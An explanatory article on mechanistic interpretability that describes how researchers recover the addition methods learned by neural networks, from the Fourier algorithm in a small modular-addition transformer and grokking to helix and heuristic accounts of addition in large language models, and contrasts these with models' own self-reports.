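# How researchers recover algorithms that AI models use but cannot describe

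## Skills, statements and the inside of a neural network

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can add two numbers without writing out any steps. Researchers who examine and alter a network's internals can sometimes work out how it reaches the sum and describe the method in words and formulas. The model itself may describe a different method when asked. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but the researchers found that it had used another method.

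The model learned that method during training. Developers design the training process, but they don't write the resulting abilities into the network themselves. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out afterwards what the network learned. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give it a practical standard of success: people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

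### Knowing how and knowing that

Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they keep it upright. They have knowledge-how, or know-how, which Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, describes as the knowledge you have when you know how to do something, such as dancing the tango or solving an equation. Propositional knowledge, or knowledge-that, is knowledge that something is the case, for instance that Ithaca is in New York State. One person can pass it on to another by saying it in a sentence. Telling a novice cyclist to steer into a fall passes on good information, but the novice will probably still not be able to stay upright.

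The same gap exists in grammar. Native English speakers say "a big red bus" and find that "a red big bus" sounds wrong, but few could state a rule for the order of adjectives. A linguist who collects enough of these judgements can write down a rule, perhaps without speaking the language especially well.

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, described many such cases. A wit makes good jokes and spots bad ones but cannot give a recipe for them. People avoided fallacies long before Aristotle worked out the rules of correct reasoning from how they argued. "Efficient practice precedes the theory of it," Ryle wrote, and he concluded that know-how does not reduce to knowledge of truths. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that know-how is a kind of knowledge of truths, or knowledge-that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out an analysis on which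 a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way she could ride. Many defenders add that she must grasp this way practically, as something to carry out, and critics find that notion obscure. The dispute is still open, but it matters less here because both camps can allow for people who do a thing well and explain it badly.

Ryle thought intelligence required more than competent performance. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a drilled circus seal performs without a fault, yet nobody calls either of them intelligent. A skilled person also notices and corrects lapses and learns from other people's examples. It is debatable whether an adding network meets that stricter standard. A network that adds reliably does have know-how in the thinner sense of being able to do something competently, whether or not one can say how. Whether it also has tacit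 knowledge of a rule is a separate question. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written out anywhere in the system but corresponds to a causal structure that guides its behaviour.

### From the question to the answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in text and outputs one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a single character. A model might split "36+59=" into the four tokens 36, +, 59 and =, though some models split every number into single digits. For each token, the network looks up a list of numbers, often thousands of entries long. That list is the starting point of the residual stream, a running list for each token position that later parts of the network read from and add to.

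The lists then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in many models. Each layer contains two main components, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain the difference between them in terms of where information goes. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a collection of simple units called neurons that processes the information within each position. If x is the list at one position when it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

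y = x + attention(x, together with the lists at earlier positions)

z = y + MLP(y)

and passes z to the next layer. Each component adds to the list and does not replace it, so something that an early layer put there can remain available much later.

In the example, the model has to produce its answer at the position of the equals sign. That token carries no information about 36 or 59, so attention has to bring this information over from the positions of the two numbers before the MLPs can combine it. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities by dividing exp of each score by the sum of exp over all the scores. If 95 has a logit of 12 and 94 has a logit of 10, then 95 is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as 94.

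Researchers can also compare candidate answers before the last layer. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) uses the residual stream at each layer to measure how far the correct digit's logit exceeds a competing digit's. It repeats the measurement on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with every prompt. Its weights stay fixed between prompts and determine how each component transforms what reaches it. Programmers write the architecture but do not choose the values of the weights. Training typically starts with random values, runs the network on text, and repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. This process includes no instructions for adding, such as lining up columns or carrying digits. If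 the trained network can add, it is because weights that perform addition also lowered its prediction error. The finished file contains billions of numbers but no written procedure for what the network does.

### Features and circuits

Researchers need meaningful units to get from those numbers to a procedure. Single neurons are usually unsuitable because most respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something, such as "this number ends in 6".

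The word "feature" causes some confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it sometimes for an internal pattern and sometimes for the property the pattern represents. Philosophers distinguish the two by calling the pattern the vehicle and the property the content. Finding out which contents a model represents, such as whether it registers the last digit of a number at all, is a different task from finding out which pattern of activations represents them.

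A circuit is a set of connected parts inside the network that together carry out one task. Lindsey and colleagues traced a simple one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with a substitute containing 30 million features, labelled features by looking at the text that activated them, and mapped how the features influenced one another on a given prompt. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the output "Austin". The Dallas features also influenced the output more directly. The substitute copies the original imperfectly, and the researchers report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they treat such a map as a hypothesis about the real model that still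 needs testing.

### Reading information out, and showing that the network uses it

A quicker way to look for information is to train a probe, a small model that reads one given fact from another model's activations. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used linear probes to read carries, sums and individual digits from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found that these became easy to read at different depths, in an orderly sequence. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), probes on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B estimated a carry-related quantity with high error until layer 24, where the error dropped just as the raw sum of the digits became readable.

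Results like these establish that the information is present at a certain depth, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Suppose a tiny network receives a two-digit number and has to output "even" or "odd". A left cell and a right cell both store the number's last digit, but the output depends only on the left cell. A probe on the right cell recovers the last digit every time and can even predict the network's answer perfectly. No amount of extra probing data would reveal that the right cell plays no part in producing that answer.

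A causal intervention can test which internal state determines the output. The researcher changes a state and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. When the network processes 36, both cells hold a 6. Overwriting the left cell with a 7 changes the output from "even" to "odd", while doing the same to the right cell has no effect on the output.

In real models, such interventions mostly take one of three forms. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Steering strengthens or weakens a chosen feature while the model runs.

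The Dallas circuit passed a test of this type. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They also steered the model while it wrote a rhyming couplet. Features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model ended the second line with "habit", and when they added "green", it ended the line with "green". The same interventions at other positions did not change the final word.

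Patching can also distinguish between two explanations of how a model adds. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified circuits that each handle one digit position, then tested whether the tens circuit also transmits the carry into the hundreds. The researchers ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578, which involves no carrying, and replaced the tens circuit's activations with those from 347 + 482, where the tens add up to 12. If the circuit handles only its own digit, the patched answer should be 528. If it also transmits the carry, the answer should be 628. They concluded that the digit circuits operate largely independently and that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

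Claims about long carries especially need this kind of test. In 555555555 + 444444448, a carry from the units has to pass through eight columns that each add up to 9. Researchers could locate the parts of small transformers that handle each column's own digits, but this did not show that the models work out the long carry. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) later confirmed that they do by patching activations in four closely studied models.

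Interventions can also mislead if the inputs are badly chosen. For *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, researchers tested whether a Llama model holds a distinct carry variable when it adds two-digit numbers. They first patched between sums with a carry and sums without one, and the results suggested that carry information appears at the last token position in the middle layers. When they patched from random sums, where the output did not depend on the carry, the method failed completely. The successful patches may have moved something that only correlated with the carry in the first set of examples.

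### Recovered descriptions and self-reports

Third-person recovery means finding out what procedure a system uses by studying it from outside, without relying on what it outputs about itself. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. This is slow, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words. When recovery succeeds, the result can be quite specific. For example, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts the finding that Llama-3.1-8B adds by placing numbers on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

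A self-report is the text a model produces when someone asks about its own states, reasons or methods. Getting one takes a few seconds. When it conflicts with a recovered description, deciding which to believe depends on what makes a recovered description correct. Correct sums alone cannot show which description is right because, as Williams and colleagues note, many different algorithms can solve the same task.

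Even if researchers have correctly described a network's algorithm as a rule, it is unclear whether the network knows that rule or only behaves in accordance with it. It is also unclear whether a model can report anything about its own computation that an outsider with the same evidence could not work out, and whether training could give it that ability. These questions matter for elicitation, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows or can do. The easiest way to do this is to ask the model, but if it uses a method it cannot describe, its answers would leave that method out or describe a different one.

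## The algorithm found in a small network trained on modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap round when they reach a fixed limit, called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 10 + 5 = 15 and dividing 15 by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Mathematicians write this as (10 + 5) mod 12 = 3.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out its method from its weights and activations. The task suits this kind of work because each number has only 113 possible values, so researchers can test the network on all 12,769 possible pairs.

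The network has one layer, with four attention heads that run in parallel and an MLP of 512 neurons. It reads three tokens: a number a, a number b and an equals sign. At the equals sign it outputs 113 logits, one for each possible answer. These logits are its only output, so it cannot describe its method in words.

### Late generalisation

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Training lowers the loss, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over the pairs. The loss is close to 0 if the network always gives the right answer a probability close to 1, and ln 113, or about 4.7, if it spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers. The researchers also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if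 training keeps pushing it back up.

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but still got most of the other pairs wrong, because it had memorised its examples. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training pairs), then climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. Judging by the answers alone, the network would have seemed not to change for a long time and then to improve suddenly.

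### Adding by rotation

The trained network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves its position k/113 of the way around the circle, so the number a is at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 radians. The network represents this position as cos(wa) and sin(wa), a pair called a Fourier feature. Adding 113 moves the position a whole number of times around the circle, back to where it started, so adding the angles for two numbers gives the angle for their sum modulo 113.

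The network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and goes through the same steps at each of them:

1. The embedding, which is the lookup table that gives each token its starting list, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).

2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the position of the sum, using the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

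   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights score each candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every question, so the output weights can store them. Step 3 is then only a weighted sum. The logit for c is the total of its scores over the five frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the total peaks when c equals (a + b) mod 113. Nanda and colleagues call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

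### A worked example with modulus 7

Take a = 3 and b = 5 with modulus 7. The sum is 8, which wraps round to 1. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a circle, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

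which is the point at 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. Scoring the seven candidates at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 gives these results:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each frequency gives a score of 0.62 to at least one wrong answer, but these wrong answers differ between frequencies, and each wrong answer's scores add up to −0.5. If these totals were the logits, the network would give the correct answer, 1, a probability of about 85%. Multiplying all the totals by three would raise this above 99.9%, so a network that already has the right method can still lower its loss by making its weights larger.

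### Why one frequency is too weak

With modulus 113 the points are much closer together. At any single frequency the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. Changing the frequency doesn't widen the gap, because 113 is prime and every frequency gives the same 113 points in a different order.

But the order does change which wrong answers come close. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two frequencies gives it a total near zero. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.961) but −0.65 at frequency 52. If the five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.59, which would make the right answer about eleven times as probable. To get a similar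 ratio from a single frequency, the network would have to multiply its scores by roughly 1,500.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, measured this effect at modulus 23 in networks that each had 128 neurons. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four, and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all eleven available frequencies.

### How a network multiplies

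Step 2 of the algorithm requires products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and most operations in a transformer are weighted sums. Attention supplies some of the products. A head computes what proportion of its reading should come from the position of a and what proportion from b, then multiplies what it reads by those proportions. In this network, the proportion for a is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

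where α and β are constants and each head has a single frequency. What the head reads also contains cosines and sines, so multiplying the two produces the required terms. Two heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The proportions of the other two heads vary in opposite directions and cancel out, so these heads only strengthen all five frequencies. The products for the remaining three frequencies therefore have to come from the MLP.

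A neuron in the MLP receives a sum and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This can replace multiplication. Squaring makes it easier to see how, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² contains the product xy. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and |x| resembles x² closely enough to serve the same purpose. He et al. tested this on a two-layer network without attention at modulus 23. They trained it with ReLU and then swapped in other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, the chance level, with x or x³.

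Squaring also produces terms that the network doesn't need. In He and colleagues' analysis, each neuron's weights follow a wave with one frequency and its own starting phase φ, and the neuron adds to the logit of candidate c an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

Only cos(w(a+b−c)) favours the right answer. The other two terms in the brackets depend on φ. They cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons, because the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The factor in front of the brackets does not cancel, so even an ideal network of this type gives the candidates 2a and 2b an extra score half as large as the right answer's. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, these are the wrong answers 6 and 3. The right answer still scores highest if the weights are large enough.

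### Evidence from the weights, the fits and the removals

Many methods could produce the same correct answers, so Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence inside the network. They first examined the embedding with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies at modulus 113, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The activations were also periodic. For example, one head's attention proportions varied with frequency 35, and one neuron's activations varied with frequency 42.

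The researchers then checked whether the network computes the quantities in the formulas. The weights connecting the 512 neurons to the 113 logits can be reproduced from ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with an error below 0.55% of the weights' total size. The activations along the ten corresponding directions should match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and these functions explained 93% to 98% of their variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the more than 1.4 million logits for all input pairs. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons were close to a simple combination of products of sines and cosines at one frequency.

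The researchers also tested whether the network uses these quantities by removing or replacing parts of its computation. The intact network had a test loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. Keeping only the part of the neurons' activations that lies along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing only that part raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability. Replacing the logits with the five fitted cosines lowered the loss to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the recovered formula does modular addition slightly better than the network itself.

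The 70% improvement makes no practical difference because the starting loss is so small. It shows only that the discarded parts weren't helping. The rise to 5.27 is much stronger evidence because it means the network has lost the ability altogether. The description also leaves 79 neurons without a close fit and 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, showed the same pattern, with three or four key frequencies each. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Nanda and colleagues then varied the number of layers, the modulus and the share of training pairs, and found a version of the algorithm in every network that used weight decay and generalised. The fit was sometimes much looser, and for a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits. Other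 researchers have argued that some small networks use a different method, nicknamed the pizza algorithm.

Networks that receive images instead of number tokens can also learn this approach. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), researchers trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, on images of modular sums. The model also grokked, represented the images as periodic features, and combined those features using the same trigonometric identities.

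### Gradual change behind the sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for traces of it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a visible jump in performance. For the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the parts of the logits that follow waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, then measured the loss. This shows how well the network would do if it relied on the algorithm alone. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. This should raise the loss a lot if the network relies on the algorithm, but barely if it relies on memorised pairs.

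During the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss both fell while restricted loss stayed high, because the network was memorising and not using the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was still answering the training pairs correctly, but it was gradually changing how it did so. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the total size of the weights also fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues call this last period cleanup, because weight decay was removing the memorised answers. The algorithm had formed well before test loss dropped, but the remains of the memorised solution were still interfering with it on new pairs.

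Test accuracy could not have revealed this, because it only measures how often the highest logit belongs to the right answer. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) explain the jump using the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. Margins can grow steadily as the waves strengthen, but an answer changes from wrong to right only when its margin passes zero. If the margins of many test pairs pass zero at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

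The researchers needed the finished network to find out which frequencies the progress measures should track. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this by trying all 56 frequencies and taking the largest excluded loss. Even so, they could not predict when the jump would come.

The boundaries between the phases also depend on the set-up. In a two-layer network that He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs at modulus 23, neurons were already starting to specialise in single frequencies by the end of memorisation. The weights kept growing while the test loss fell, and they shrank only in a slow final stage. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the weights were already shrinking while the algorithm formed.

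### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch from memorising to a general rule to weight decay, which favours more efficient circuits. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits with the same total size of weights. A circuit that memorises has to store more for every additional training pair, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows, while a circuit that implements a general rule handles new pairs without storing more. Above some critical number of training pairs, the rule is more efficient, and further training shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the general one. The switch is delayed because the network takes longer to learn the rule than to memorise the answers.

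This theory predicts that a network that has already grokked will go back to memorising if it continues training on a set well below the critical size. It also predicts that a network trained on a set close to the critical size will improve late but only partly. Varma and colleagues observed both effects, with test accuracy reaching 83% in one case of partial improvement. Nanda and colleagues' results with different amounts of data also fit the theory. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

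Weight decay may not be essential to grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, meaning a constraint on training such as weight decay or randomly switching off neurons. But in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks grokked on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, and their weights grew throughout. So efficiency under weight decay is at best one of several possible reasons for a network to switch.

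Two papers from 2026 address how long the switch takes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats this as a separate question from which solution wins, which Varma and colleagues' theory answers. Pracher and colleagues start from the error that weight decay leaves behind after memorisation. Since weight decay constantly pulls the weights down, the network never fits its training answers exactly. In their simplified model, the fraction of a pattern in the answers that remains unlearned is

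2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay and Λ measures how readily changes in the weights can strengthen that pattern in the output. If Λ is 18 times λ, a tenth of the pattern is missing, and if Λ is only twice λ, half of it is missing. The remaining error pushes training to strengthen exactly the waves that the network represents poorly, and Λ grows for those waves in turn.

The theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this on an 84-by-90 grid of training settings for a simple network and on a smaller grid for a one-block transformer. But they note that models that learn no new features can show the same timing, so this supports the theory less than it may appear to.

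### Why training arrives at waves

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive from the training data why the general rule consists of sines and cosines. With modulus 7 and a = 2, for example, the answer is b shifted by two places, so 0 gives 2, 1 gives 3 and 6 wraps round to 1. Each value of a corresponds to such a shift. Wang and colleagues show that while the weights are small, these shifts determine the leading part of how the weights change.

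Shifting by two places and then by three is the same as shifting by five, and the order makes no difference. Shifts therefore share a set of patterns, each of which a shift only multiplies by a constant. A shift by one place is enough to find them. Each value in a pattern must be the same constant ω times the value before it, and the pattern must repeat after seven places, so ω⁷ = 1. Only waves that complete a whole number of cycles in seven places satisfy this. These waves are the Fourier features, which therefore follow from how shifts combine.

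It follows that the waves at different frequencies hardly affect one another early in training. Let A, B and O be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's weights for a, for b and for the output. Once their phases line up, they change approximately as

dA/dt = C·B·O − λA

with matching equations for B and O, where C is a positive constant and λ is the weight decay. If all three strengths equal s, the rate of change is s(Cs − λ), which is positive only if s is greater than λ/C. A frequency that starts below this threshold dies out, and one that starts above it grows faster and faster.

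Wang and colleagues saw this filtering in a two-layer network trained on 80% of the pairs, with 10% of the training answers replaced by random numbers. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew each concentrated on a single frequency. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and got every test pair wrong. With moderate weight decay, it learned to add without memorising the wrong answers. With twice as much, training failed.

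He and colleagues explain which frequency comes to dominate a neuron, although their analysis starts from the Fourier description. The random starting weights contain every frequency, each with its own strength and phases. The frequencies grow side by side, each fastest when its output phase is twice its input phase. Training also pulls the phases towards this alignment, and stronger frequencies align faster, so a small early advantage compounds. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the best-aligned one will very probably dominate. They compare the starting weights to lottery tickets. Their explanation fits the differences between Nanda and colleagues' five networks, which had the same architecture and task but different starting weights. One ended up with frequencies 40, 44 and 53, and another with 17, 32, 42 and 51.

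The theory covers simpler cases than the transformer in which Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm. Both sets of proofs concern two-layer networks without attention that start with small weights, and they mainly address the early part of training. He and colleagues' main results also assume a squaring activation instead of ReLU and training on all the pairs. In their experiments at modulus 23, the neurons covered all eleven frequencies, so their account better explains why individual neurons specialise than why a transformer keeps only five of its 56 frequencies. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, and the frequencies they derived from the data appeared in the trained networks.

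## How large language models add numbers internally

The small network in the previous section learned only modular addition. A large language model learns addition from ordinary text, along with grammar, geography and everything else that helps it predict the next token, and its sums don't wrap round at a fixed limit. So researchers had no guarantee that they would find anything in a language model as tidy as the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

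By 2023 researchers knew the general route that numbers take through a large language model. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, confirmed it in four open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3). On a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. When the researchers kept this route in Llama3-8B and replaced all other activations with averages, the correct answer retained 96% of its normal score, on a scale where 0 is the score with every component averaged out.

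These models represent numbers up to some limit as single tokens, so they have to output "158" all at once instead of digit by digit. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about what the MLPs do with the two numbers they receive.

### A rough total and an exact last digit

Lindsey and colleagues mapped how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, measured each feature's activity at the equals sign, and plotted it on a grid with one number along each axis. A feature that tracks the approximate size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that tracks last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

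For 36 + 59, two sets of features work in parallel. One set estimates the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other set finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two sets give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

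The estimate can be a few units off without changing the answer, because numbers with the correct last digit are ten apart. The tens digit comes from the estimate, so the method has no separate step for carrying a one, although Claude described such a step when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" a lookup table feature because it acts like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. It was also active in many texts that contain no addition sign. In one astronomical table, a measurement started at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. In a list of academic references, the feature was active just before the model predicted the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

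The researchers then replaced the feature in the reference example with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is good evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for sums and citations. Researchers have not yet explained how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add.

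The same features can also supply an intermediate result, as when the model correctly answers 27 for (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 push towards the output "9" by default, but other features respond to the multiplication that follows and let later parts of the network use the 9 as an input. Lindsey and colleagues offer these findings as proof that such mechanisms exist, but do not claim that the model does every sum this way.

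### Neurons that each apply a small rule

Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual neurons instead of substitute features. They measured each neuron's effect by replacing its activation with the one from a run on a different problem, and found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. They then plotted when each of these neurons is active, and many had patterns that a person can describe. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is strongly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range.

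No single neuron determines the answer. The researchers propose that the model picks the correct answer because many rules each favour it a little. A made-up example shows how this could work for 226 − 68. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. In the real models, some neurons respond to both numbers and promote possible results directly. Others respond to a property of just one number, such as being even, and pass that information to later layers.

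Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. They sorted the neurons automatically by measuring how much the prompts that activate a neuron overlap with the prompts that a rule covers. This matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation to at least one rule. To test whether the rules matter, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that the rule covers fell by 29% on average, from a starting point of 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from all the rules that apply to a given problem did much more damage. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint from 23,000 training steps onwards.

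The researchers also asked why Llama3-8B sometimes gets sums wrong. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more applicable neurons on average, which suggests that the errors were not caused by too few rules applying to the problem. When the model answered correctly, the applicable neurons together promoted the right answer slightly more strongly.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise the answers to particular sums. They also acknowledge that people chose the categories of rules, so some of the apparent order among the rules may come from the researchers.

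### Adding on several circles at once

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025) gave a very different description of two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and of Llama3.1-8B. They found that the activations for a number a are close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine of a for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line plus a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring, and they call this combination of a line and four circles a generalised helix.

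The periods suit a number system in base 10. Position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and position on the circle of period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle, as in the small network. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of angles | What this says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
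| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

As in the small network, one circle is not enough. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, so a small error there turns 95 into 94 or 96. The circle of period 2 separates neighbouring numbers by half a turn. The linear part is needed to distinguish 95 from 195, which have identical positions on all four circles.

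To check that the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activations for its first number with the fitted helix for another number, and measured how much the logit of the new sum's answer rose. The other number's real activations raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21, each at its best layer. A fit of the same size made from powers of the number raised it by 3.09.

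They found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Individual neurons fit this account reasonably well. About 1% of them are enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts, and replacing their inputs with fitted waves of the four periods preserves roughly 75% of the performance.

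The evidence is weakest for the step that combines the two input helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model takes in helices for 36 and 59 and produces one for 95, but they could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines that would combine them. They assume that the model uses the trigonometric identities from the previous section. The helix for the sum also influenced the answer less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they allow that rotation may be only one of several methods used in parallel.

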